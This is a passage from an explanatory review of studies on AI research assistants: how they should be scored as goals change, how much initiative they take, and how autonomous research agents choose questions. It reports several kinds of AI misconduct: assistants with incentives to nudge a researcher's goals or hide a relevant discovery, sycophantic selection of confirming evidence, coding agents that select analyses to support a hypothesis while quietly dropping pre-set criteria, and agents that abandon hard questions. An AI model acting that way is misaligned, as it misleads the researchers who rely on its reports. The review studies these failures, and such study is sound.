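If the assistant is scored against the researcher's final goal, a successful nudge adds 5 to its score. A nudge that works one time in ten raises the assistant's average score from 3 to 3.5. The researcher ends up satisfied, so an end-of-project survey wouldn't reveal the problem. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so training can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information.

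If the assistant is scored by the researcher's original goal, it no longer gains from this nudge. But suppose the assistant discovers that only this hospital still uses the drug. A researcher who learned this might sensibly decide that the smaller question now matters more. The assistant would score 1.6 by the original goal if it reported the discovery and the researcher switched, and 3 if it kept quiet. It therefore has an incentive to hide a good reason for changing course. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment lock-in.

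Scoring an assistant by the person's original goal doesn't even guarantee that the person keeps that goal. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has stopped wanting it.

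The numbers are the same for the manipulative nudge and the honest discovery. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, the same influence can look acceptable or objectionable depending on the story told about the same mathematics. The two cases here differ in how the researcher came to change their mind, through relevant evidence or through a slanted choice of what to show them. A score based only on the goals and the results can't capture this difference. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people express preferences about how their own goals change.

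### Between the original goal and the final one

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an assistant when goals can change. One uses the original goals, another uses the final goals, and four others adjust whose judgement counts, how far ahead the assistant looks or how much influence it may have.

| Assistant's score depends on | Why it is attractive | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
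| The goal held at each moment | Every stage of the researcher's thinking counts | An unwelcome nudge pays off if the later satisfaction lasts long enough |
| The next step only | The assistant has no reason to plan for easier goals later | It can still offer the research equivalent of clickbait, and it plans badly |
| The goals the researcher would have had without the assistant | Goals can develop naturally | It gives no credit for better goals that the assistant made possible, and can still reward unwanted influence |
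| The goal held at each moment, with no influence on goals allowed | It rules out nudging | Often the only permitted option is to do nothing |

The last two are especially awkward for research. Without the assistant, the researcher might never have heard about the labels, and a ban on influencing goals could prevent the assistant from mentioning them.

A seventh approach is to treat one goal as the correct one, such as the goal the researcher would endorse on reflection. This is a strong description of good help, and it seems to handle both versions of the example. A researcher who knew how the assistant had slanted the options would probably reject the nudge, and one who knew that only one hospital still used the drug would probably welcome the switch.

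The goal a researcher would choose after reflection is much harder to use as a score. Somebody has to decide how much this imagined researcher knows, how long they reflect and whose objections they hear, and experts who disagree about a field's priorities may still disagree after long reflection. The assistant also supplies much of the material that the real researcher reflects on. Even if everyone agreed on the right goal, Carroll and colleagues show that pursuing it could still push the person away from it, as happened to the poet.

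The eighth approach requires unanimity. The assistant may do something only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every goal the researcher might come to hold. Among the options that pass, it should not choose one if another is better by some goals and worse by none. This rule blocks the nudge, which lowers the score by the original goal from 3 to 1.6. It would probably allow a quick count of the labels that predate the change in procedure. But a pivot takes time away from the old question, so it will usually score worse than doing nothing by the original goal and be blocked, even when it is a good idea.

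Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their deliberately simple examples show that each failure can occur, but not how often. They also point out that people help friends whose goals are changing without having solved this problem, so an assistant might make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect score to maximise.

### Helping before there is a question

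Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, test whether AI can help when a researcher has only a vague feeling that something is off. They propose that people steer while AI widens the range of ideas by challenging assumptions. People then reflect and correct the direction, and the cycle repeats until the feeling becomes a research proposal.

The benchmark TF-Bench has 52 short "inspirations" in four fields: cancer prognosis, single-cell genomics, extreme weather and brain networks. A language model drafted them and people revised them. Forty hint at a scientific problem, such as a suspicion that a model reading pathology slides loses the overall picture as it zooms in. The other twelve have no obvious link to the field. For example, the system must turn a description of luggage that wouldn't fit until somebody rearranged it into a proposal about extreme weather.

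Yu and Qiu's system, InciteResearch, starts with two rounds of dialogue meant to draw out what bothers the researcher, why it matters, what limits apply and what kind of work they like. It then lists hidden assumptions in the field and picks the one whose removal scores highest on feasibility multiplied by novelty. It builds a proposal and checks whether each part is necessary. Two language models rated these proposals from 1 to 5, along with proposals that the same underlying model wrote from a simpler prompt.

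| Inspirations | System | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the field (40) | InciteResearch | 4.17 | 3.01 | 4.38 |
| | Simple prompt | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.98 |
| Unrelated (12) | InciteResearch | 4.33 | 3.17 | 4.42 |
| | Simple prompt | 3.45 | 3.62 | 3.63 |

InciteResearch scored higher on novelty and potential impact but lower on feasibility. Yu and Qiu's overall figures give the group of 12 unrelated inspirations as much weight as the group of 40 related ones. Weighting each inspiration equally reduces the lead in novelty from 0.58 to 0.42. Removing the stage that challenges assumptions lowered overall novelty the most, from 4.25 to 3.50. Novelty fell to 3.73 without the opening dialogue and to 4.19 without the final check.

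These scores may overstate the system's quality. The judges' instructions define novelty partly in terms of broken assumptions, and InciteResearch has a stage for producing them. InciteResearch also generated about ten times as much text as the simple prompt in the one case where Yu and Qiu report the amount. Human ratings support the models' scores in one of the four fields, cancer. Two professors rated 26 of the cancer proposals without knowing which system had written them, and their ratings agreed moderately well with the models' (a weighted kappa of 0.62, against 0.75 between the professors).

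The experiment also didn't test the division of roles. The inspirations were fixed texts, so no researcher could respond to the system's questions in their own way or correct its direction. After the opening dialogue, the system chose which assumption to break and carried on to the finished proposal by itself, so it did much of the steering. It was also instructed to keep the original topic and treat the user's later answers as constraints, which could lock in a topic the researcher was about to outgrow.

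Yu and Qiu describe the finished proposal as a clearer form of what the researcher may already know, but none of the three ratings measures whether it is. A system that replaced the researcher's half-formed idea with a more novel one would score well. InciteResearch got its highest ratings on the unrelated inspirations, where the person had contributed the least. An experiment to find out whose idea the proposal is would need researchers with real half-formed ideas, who could reject a direction and say whether the result was what they had been trying to express.

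## What do experiments show when the assistant leads more or less?

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, came closer to that experiment. They asked 54 researchers to develop new ideas in their own fields with an AI system, and varied how much of the process the researchers could control. Forty were doctoral students, and the rest were postdocs, professors and research scientists. Their fields ranged from chemistry to education. Each spent about 35 to 40 minutes turning an idea into a draft research plan that covered related work, goals and methods.

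The system had three parts. One suggested ideas from the researcher's keywords, one searched the literature and wrote the draft, and one criticised the draft and suggested improvements. Eighteen researchers worked at each level of control. Afterwards they filled in two standard questionnaires, one on how well the system had supported their creativity and one on how much effort the task took. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

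| Control | What the researcher could do after choosing an idea | Creativity support | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept the draft and its revisions, or ask for new ones | 59.7 | 50.4 |
| Medium | Also choose papers, request changes to a section and pick from suggested improvements | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| Intensive | Also edit the text and respond to the system's criticisms | 63.2 | 51.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the medium level had enough controls to be a burden but too few to be empowering. That is plausible, but the dip could also be due to chance, since the differences in creativity support (p = 0.353) and effort (p = 0.882) were not significant. Liu and colleagues had calculated that they would need 160 people to detect a medium-sized effect, which wasn't practical with sessions this long. They also excluded three people with extreme ratings, which left 17 in each group.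 The study therefore can't establish whether control makes a difference.

The three levels also differed less than their names suggest. At every level, the researcher supplied the keywords, picked an idea and could rewrite it before the system wrote anything else. So researchers always had the same control over the question, and only their control over the plan and the writing varied.

This may help explain why the level of control had little to do with whose work the researchers thought the result was. Of the 51 researchers in the analysis, 8 called it human work, 16 AI work and 27 co-created. One doctoral student with intensive control claimed 70 percent of the credit because the idea was their own and the AI had only polished it. Another with the same level of control gave the AI 80 percent because it had supplied the technical details for carrying out the idea.

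In interviews, the researchers described putting less effort into having ideas and more into checking them. One couldn't tell whether the social network analysis the system recommended suited their question. Others wanted to know why it had cited a particular paper. When one researcher asked for more detail in one sentence, the system replaced the whole paragraph and lost important information. A research scientist enjoyed getting ideas so quickly but expected to end up with more than they could ever carry out. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the shift is self-reported and its size is unknown.

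Some tools try to make this checking easier. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe CoQuest as one of the earlier ones. It proposed research questions, let the researcher give feedback on them and displayed a graph of related papers. Radensky's dissertation, *Mixed-Initiative Methods for Verifiable, Controllable Creation in Scientific Research* (2025), presents two newer tools. Scideator generates ideas by recombining elements of existing papers, and the scientist can see and change which elements it combines. Papers-to-Posts turns a paper into a blog post and shows which parts of the paper the model used and which it left out.

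Radensky argues that scientists benefit more from AI suggestions when they can check the suggestions against their goals and redirect them. Showing scientists what the model left out seems especially useful for steering because it can reveal gaps in the options.

### Asking, suggesting and rewriting

The evidence in *Timing Matters* for letting people think before they see a model's ideas is weaker than its headline result suggests. Sixty people came up with arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who thought first averaged 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9 for those who had GPT-4 from the start, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas didn't differ significantly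 between the groups either.

People who thought first had ideas that overlapped less with the model's, but the design makes this likely, since they wrote at least three ideas before seeing any of the model's. The effect on how people felt is more convincing. On a seven-point scale, those who thought first rated their ownership of the result at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for those who started with the model. Those who started with the model also rated their own creativity lower after the task than before it.

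How the assistant responds to a person's idea may matter more than who goes first. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Three groups wrote down an idea before the model helped. The model then rewrote the first group's ideas in a single step. It gave the second group alternatives and ways to develop them. It gave the third group facts and an analogy to help them think of alternatives, then asked questions about the one they chose. A fourth group had an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness.

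| Help from the model | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Asks | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Quality improved significantly over no help only when the model asked questions or rewrote the idea. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, a model that asks questions leads the conversation, and one that rewrites the idea leads the task. Leading the conversation produced about two-thirds of the gain in quality, and the ideas stayed more diverse, measured by how far each idea was, on average, from the others in its group.

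It also took people more effort, which may be part of why it worked. Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each group that used AI. When the model rewrote the idea, 90 percent of people accepted the new version without adding anything. When it asked questions, most developed their idea substantially. One person had suggested using car cameras for video calls. After the model pointed out that the cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a security system.

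In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. The model's questions and rewrites again improved quality, by almost the same amount. Maier and colleagues also tried a version in which the model led in several steps and people chose from its options at each one. These ideas were about as diverse as those that came from questions, so the loss of diversity may come from rewriting everything at once rather than from the model leading. But people felt less ownership of these ideas than of ideas the model had rewritten in one step, even though they had made a choice at each step.

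These results seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' findings, in which simulated users discovered more about what they wanted from concrete options than from questions. The results may differ because Maier's participants already had an idea to develop and the questions came with new information. A researcher who can't yet say what is wrong with the labels may need options, but a good question may be more useful to one who has a rough plan for comparing hospitals.

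### After the help stops

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) found that an assistant that guided people to their own answers left them worse at finding answers alone. In their first experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a bottle. During three practice rounds, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding their own, and some saw nothing. Then everyone played a computer game for a minute and tried a new object without help.

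People who had seen the strategies were now less original than those who had never had help (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never had help. During practice, their own entries scored about half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ideas they were shown, so they may not have relied on those ideas much.

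The second experiment used word puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). Among 640 people, those who had practised with hints later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles by themselves than those who had practised without AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

This doesn't contradict Maier and colleagues, who didn't test people without the model afterwards. Kumar's guidance was also a fixed text that couldn't respond to anyone's ideas. The unaided test came a minute after the practice, so its result might reflect a brief distraction rather than a lasting loss of skill.

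In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), people thought of unusual uses for objects with a partner. They were as original with GPT-4 as with another person, and seeing highly creative ideas improved their later performance. So ideas from other people or a model can also be a good start.

*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared programmers working with and without a language model. With the model, they wrote better code with a similar number of unique ideas, but they spent less time generating ideas, and their solutions to algorithmic tasks were more alike. They didn't use the time they saved to think more creatively. This may be sensible when the task is to write working code, but in research, saving time is useful partly because the time could go into finding a better question.

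### Speaking up without being asked

In most experiments so far, researchers set in advance when the assistant would help, or participants decided when to use it. Fewer studies have tested assistants that choose when to help, and those studies are mostly small.

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a person secretly played an AI assistant while participants explored data on a dashboard. This person intervened 70 times without being asked. Some interventions helped people find the right chart, some explained what a measure meant or where the data came from, and some corrected a value that the user seemed to have misread. Others only asked whether help would be welcome. Telling the researcher that the hospital's labels changed meaning would be like the interventions that explained the data. But a human chose when to speak, so the study can't show whether a model would choose well.

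*ProactiveVA* (2025) tested a real agent that offers help during data analysis. Users added an average of eight of its suggestions to their notes, and one reported that its comments had corrected their misinterpretations of the data. Another user followed the agent at first because they didn't know the system. Once they had more ideas of their own, they took over the exploration and left the agent to summarise the data. This is close to what Allen and Horvitz meant by mixed initiative, since the lead passed from the agent to the user as the user learned more.

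Programmers' reactions to AI suggestions depended on timing. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 24 developers worked 17 percent more efficiently when suggestions came at natural pauses, such as after finishing a function. When suggestions came too often, some began to wait for the AI before attempting a problem themselves. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study in which developers generally rejected unprompted suggestions made just after they had declined an edit.

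The same study found that developers responded faster to unprompted suggestions than to ones they had requested. The researchers think this is because suggestions fitted to the current work are easier to understand. But the unprompted suggestions also contained more ready-to-use code, while developers often made requests to get information, so the study was comparing different kinds of help. Developers may also have responded faster because they checked less.

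*Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (2026) cites earlier research in which users who wanted to stay in charge found unprompted suggestions intrusive, and ignored them or used them only as a last resort. Many researchers would probably react the same way to an assistant that proposed new questions every afternoon.

All of these assistants helped with a task someone had already chosen. They corrected a reading, explained a column or offered a piece of code. None of the studies tested an assistant that interrupted to suggest a change of direction, so they are better evidence for telling the researcher about the labels than for proposing a new project about them.

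### Following too readily

An assistant can also do damage by leaving the lead entirely to the researcher. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. Besides flattery, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts cases where a model proceeds as if the user's premise were true or omits a correction it should have made, so sycophancy can be a failure to take initiative. If the researcher in the hospital case blames the sequencing machines, an assistant could spend a week comparing machines, report every result accurately and never mention the labels.

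*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how a sycophantic assistant can mislead someone without saying anything false. In the study's guessing game, players saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

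Suppose a player thinks these two rules are equally likely. Suppose also that 100 sets of numbers fit the true rule and only 10 of those fit the narrow one. If a chatbot picks its next example at random from the 100, there is a 90 percent chance that the example breaks the narrow rule, and the player can then discard that rule. But if the chatbot picks from the 10 that fit the player's guess, its examples never break the narrow rule. Each example also has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one. Every example therefore makes the narrow rule seem ten times more likely relative to the true one, and after two examples the player is 99 percent sure of the wrong rule.

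The player's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to their guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that people in this position get no closer to the truth on average, although each is likely to become more confident.

Then 557 people played the game with GPT-5.1. Each player stated a guess and their confidence in it three times, and the chatbot showed them a new example between guesses.

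| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the player's guess. Random examples helped much more than this default did, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Contradicting the player also seems to have helped less than random examples, which suggests that people most need evidence chosen independently of their theory. An assistant that argues with the researcher about the sequencing machines may be less useful than one that reports whatever is unusual in the hospital's records.

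The game was short and abstract, and nobody had much at stake. A researcher also has other sources of evidence, and colleagues who may object. But a researcher who asks an assistant to "find out whether the machines explain this" has chosen the evidence in advance in much the same way.

### Pressure on the analysis

Telling the assistant to be tough can introduce errors. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model summaries of made-up study results and collected 480 reports interpreting the results. They asked for a neutral description, complete honesty, a persistent search for anything significant, or brutal criticism. Another model compared each report with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the reports' conclusions were wrong.

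| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect that fails a robustness check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When told to be brutal, the model nearly always explained away a real effect, for instance by calling the results suspiciously uniform. A researcher who demands harsh criticism to avoid flattery could therefore abandon a good lead. The 100 percent figure is stranger, because when the model was asked to look for significance in a study that was too small, it usually declined to claim an effect but then described the result as a credible finding of no effect. The model made this error under pressure, but it wasn't agreeing with the user. It drew no wrong conclusions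 from the summaries of misleading effects, perhaps because the failed check gave it a definite problem to cite.

Coding agents that run the analysis themselves can go wrong in more ways, because they also choose the methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a dataset that 73 teams of human researchers had already used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each set of instructions.

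When the prompt told the agents to act as a researcher who believed the hypothesis, their conclusions barely changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. But when the prompt told them to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code's support rose from 2 runs to 18, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5.

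Claude Code's estimates hardly changed under the biased instruction, but it drew the opposite conclusion from them. In the ordinary runs, it often wrote down in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six results being negative and significant. It did this less often under the biased instruction, and the number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from 10 in 20 to 2 in 20. A researcher who had set the rule beforehand could have checked the conclusion against it, but the change would not be visible to someone who read only the conclusion.

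The wording of a request can matter more than its purpose. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026) in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as scientific misconduct. But when the request was presented as a way to report uncertainty, they searched many versions of the analysis and produced inflated results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) also found that selective reporting depends on the model and the context, and in one of its tests Claude refused to pick the most compelling finding. So an agent's refusal in one setting is poor evidence of what it will do in another.

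More capable models may be less easily swayed, but the evidence is inconsistent. Research reviewed in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that larger models and those trained to reason are better at resisting a user's repeated objections. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak link between reasoning skill and resistance to wrong suggestions. On its probability exercises, performance fell by 34 percent on average when a wrong answer came with a justification that one of the models had written earlier, and by 7 and 11 percent when a wrong suggestion was presented in two other ways. Researchers create a similar situation when they paste one model's argument into a conversation with another.

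These findings weaken the idea that it is always safe to let the person lead. In Alizadeh's experiment, Claude Code failed by doing what the user had asked. A good assistant would have taken enough initiative to say that the estimates didn't support the conclusion, and left the researcher to decide what to do.

### Measuring an hour of a long project

A typical player finished Batista and Griffiths's game in under six minutes, and the experiment on writing arguments took half an hour. Even Liu and colleagues gave researchers less than an hour with the system. Their participants had no time to find out that a lead was wrong, let alone change direction. The longer, five-day study followed programmers rather than researchers.

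The measures also have weaknesses. Asking people how supported they felt may favour an assistant that agrees with them. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people rated sycophantic answers as better than others and were more willing to use them again. Outside raters avoid this bias, but they judge only the written idea. Nobody carried out the research plans from Liu's study, and one of the doctoral students who wrote them warned that "it can be a completely different story once you start working in the lab".

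## Which decisions do AI research systems leave to people?

In most of those experiments, a person was at the keyboard throughout, but AI research systems can work alone for hours, so their designers have to decide in advance which decisions to leave to a person. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: setting the research area, formulating and selecting a specific question, and choosing which outputs to report. These correspond to the agenda, question and reporting decisions described earlier.

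### Where to look

People set the research area in every system described here, but much more loosely in some than in others. Google's Co-Scientist, which generates scientific hypotheses, starts from a goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. The goal can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in 2026). When the researchers looked for new uses of existing drugs, they limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer.

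The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, carries out machine-learning research and writes it up as a paper. Fujimura points out that the user picks the subfield. The first version also needed a code template to build on, but a second version in 2025 removed that requirement.

AutoDiscovery, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, starts from a dataset instead of a topic. This leaves the subject open, but the system can test only what the data cover. If the hospital's table recorded each patient's response but not when staff labelled it, AutoDiscovery couldn't compare the early labels with the later ones.

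Even a vague description of the area can have a large effect. Fujimura developed a research agent over 13 trial runs, changing the instructions each time. The table shows four of the runs.

| What the instructions said about the area | What most candidate questions were about | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "AI-era" problems welcome | AI models and tools for them (9 of 16) | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
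| Computer science, for future AI researchers to read | AI behaviour and research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners to read | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Ranking documents in a search system |
| Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of PFAS chemicals in drinking water |

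Some runs also differed in the underlying model and in other parts of the instructions, so the sentences about the area may not explain all the difference. People can steer an agent without meaning to. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, apparently because Fujimura had limited the agent's own storage and computing time.

### What exactly to ask

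Once it has a goal, Co-Scientist runs several agents based on Google's Gemini model. Each has its own job:

1. **The scientist** writes the goal, and the system turns it into criteria such as novelty and feasibility, which the scientist can adjust.
2. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists.
3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
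4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses.
5. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, and a meta-review agent passes recurring criticisms back to the others. The cycle then repeats.
6. **The scientist** reads the top-ranked hypotheses and decides what to test.

The scientist can also revise the goal, comment on a hypothesis or add a new one during the cycle. Otherwise, the tournament ranks the hypotheses, and so largely determines which ones the scientist chooses from. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a tournament like this can favour hypotheses that persuade the judging model over ones that are true.

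Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist's ratings in its own tournament kept rising as it spent more time on a goal, on average across 203 goals. The evidence from people is weaker. Biomedical experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, while four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

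In a more striking test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance end up in so many species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces use the tails of different viruses, which matched a discovery the group had made but not yet published. This is good evidence that the system can answer a hard question, but the researchers chose the question, and they already knew that it was worth asking and had an answer.

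Given a subfield by the user, The AI Scientist generates its own ideas, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and has another model review it. In the second version, an agent manages the search through a branching tree of experiments.

People give AutoDiscovery a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the dataset, plans an analysis, runs the code and interprets the result. The system then chooses what to investigate next using Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much a result changes the probability the model assigns to a hypothesis. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) estimate this by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it.

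Suppose the hypothesis is that the hospital's later samples include more responders than its earlier ones, and 3 of the model's 10 answers before the analysis are "true". The method adds one imaginary vote for each side, so the initial belief is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.33. After the model is given the result, 9 of its 10 new answers are "true". Adding these to the earlier votes gives (3 + 9 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.59. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise. A move from 0.58 to 0.77 would not count, because the belief was already above 0.5.

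The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on earlier results. To choose which branch to extend, it gives each a score:

(surprises in the branch)/n + C × √(2 ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the point where the branches split, and C controls how much the system explores. Suppose the system has tested ten hypotheses about hospitals, four of them surprising, and two about patients' age, neither surprising. If C is 1, hospitals score 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and age scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The system tests a hypothesis about age next because it has tested so few of them. If hypotheses about age keep turning out unsurprising, the bonus for age will shrink and the system will return to hospitals.

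Agarwal and colleagues tested a search guided by Bayesian surprise on 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other ways of searching. People with graduate degrees in science or engineering were surprised by 67 percent of the findings they rated. Three other searches relied on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and 11 to 21 percent of their findings surprised the raters. But the raters considered the findings from all four searches about equally interesting and useful.

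In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues gave the AutoDiscovery system data on 1,097 breast cancer patients and let it test 100 hypotheses without guidance. They judged none of the results clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing notes of at most 47 words each on 26 of the hypotheses, and the team gave the notes to the system for a second run of 500 hypotheses.

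This time, one of the highest-ranked findings was that lobular tumours, which doctors had considered unresponsive to immunotherapy, had more active immune-checkpoint genes than the more common ductal tumours. The difference also appeared in a separate group of patients, although it was small, and laboratory tests of tumour tissue supported the idea that immune cells were active there. Earlier studies had found signs of this, but Majumder and colleagues extended the finding across subtypes of the disease.

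The oncologist's notes probably helped, but the second run was also five times as large, so the comparison can't show how much. If they did help, four hours of a specialist's time gave the system information about what mattered that its own measure of surprise didn't capture.

The hosted version of AutoDiscovery lets users steer in this way from the start. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users upload data, describe the context, set the number of hypotheses and can add an intent, such as lessons from an earlier run. The description influences the model's initial beliefs, so it can also affect which results count as surprising. If a researcher mentions that the labelling procedure changed, a difference between early and late labels might be less surprising, which would make the system less likely to pursue it.

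### Five questions chosen by an agent

After the trial runs, Fujimura tested how an agent would choose its own field and topic within a broad area. The instructions suggested societal problems that open data could help with, but specified no field or topic. The agent had 12 hours to produce a draft using a laptop and online language models, and nobody gave it research advice while it worked.

The agent first wrote down the three most obvious questions. Then it listed at least six recent technologies and looked for fields outside computer science where each might let someone make a previously impossible judgement. This produced 15 to 17 candidate questions per run. It discarded many, for instance because no public data could confirm the answer or because the answer followed from the definitions. It scored the rest, had a second model criticise the top five, and chose the one with the highest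 total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Fujimura had written this procedure, so a person had decided what would count as a good question even though the agent made the choice.

The agent chose these five questions:

- Can corrections to yearly satellite data improve the detection of tree-cover change in the United States?
- How much do published weather forecasts reveal about the chance that several places will pass a temperature threshold together?
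- Does returning to the same locations give better estimates of change in Swiss crop diversity?
- How should researchers choose training examples to find small wetlands in satellite data?
- Do satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water conditions?

All five questions are respectable, but they cover a narrow range. Four use the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others. Fujimura attributes this partly to the model and partly to the procedure, which required a recent technology with public data and answers the agent could check. The second model's criticism never changed which question the agent chose, but it improved the comparisons and measurements in every run.

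Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then each reviewed every finished paper twice. As full papers for a strong conference or journal, they averaged 5.4 out of 10 from Gemini and 4.1 from Muse. Gemini considered all five papers good enough for a workshop, where standards are lower. Muse agreed in 3 of its 10 reviews and called the other 7 borderline. Neither clearly recommended any paper for the main programme of a top conference.

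Both AI reviewers scored the papers well for correctness but poorly for generality and clarity. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. So the agent was better at answering its questions than at finding questions with uncertain answers. No human experts had evaluated the papers, and nobody had checked the reviewers' scores against human decisions, so the exact scores mean little.

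### Asking permission to pivot

An agent that chooses its own questions can drop them when they become difficult. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, worry about the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest. They tested a remedy in Station, a simulated research community in which six AI agents choose directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. People provide the main research question and the materials, such as a trained model to study.

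After a warm-up period, each agent sends a proposal to a Supervisor, explaining why its direction matters and why a human researcher would care. The agent also commits to the direction for at least 60 ticks of a 300-tick run, and must ask to change it sooner.

The Supervisor is a model, and no person intervenes during a run. Du and Chung tell it to approve most initial proposals and reject nearly all early requests to pivot, unless the agent cannot continue in its current direction. It can veto a pivot but may not propose directions itself. Every 50 ticks, each agent must review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert, a step called Meta Reflection.

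Du and Chung tested Station by giving its agents the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers, withholding the findings and counting how many the agents rediscovered. The agents rediscovered an average of 62.7 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for a multi-agent version of OpenAI's Codex and 14.4 to 20.6 percent for the second version of The AI Scientist. Some of the models may have seen the papers' findings in training, but the other systems used the same models and did much worse.

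They then removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection and repeated one of the three tasks, which asked whether a game-playing program makes plans.

| System on the planning task | Findings rediscovered | Average time on one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% | 67.0 ticks |
| Station without Supervisor and Meta Reflection | 57.9% | 55.5 ticks |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 6.1–19.2% | – |
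| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | – |

The drop from 75.8 to 57.9 percent suggests that the two mechanisms help, but each figure comes from only three runs. Du and Chung didn't test the mechanisms separately, so the effect of the pivot rule alone is unknown. Station kept most of its lead over the other systems without the two mechanisms, so most of that lead must come from something else, such as the mix of models or the way agents share results.

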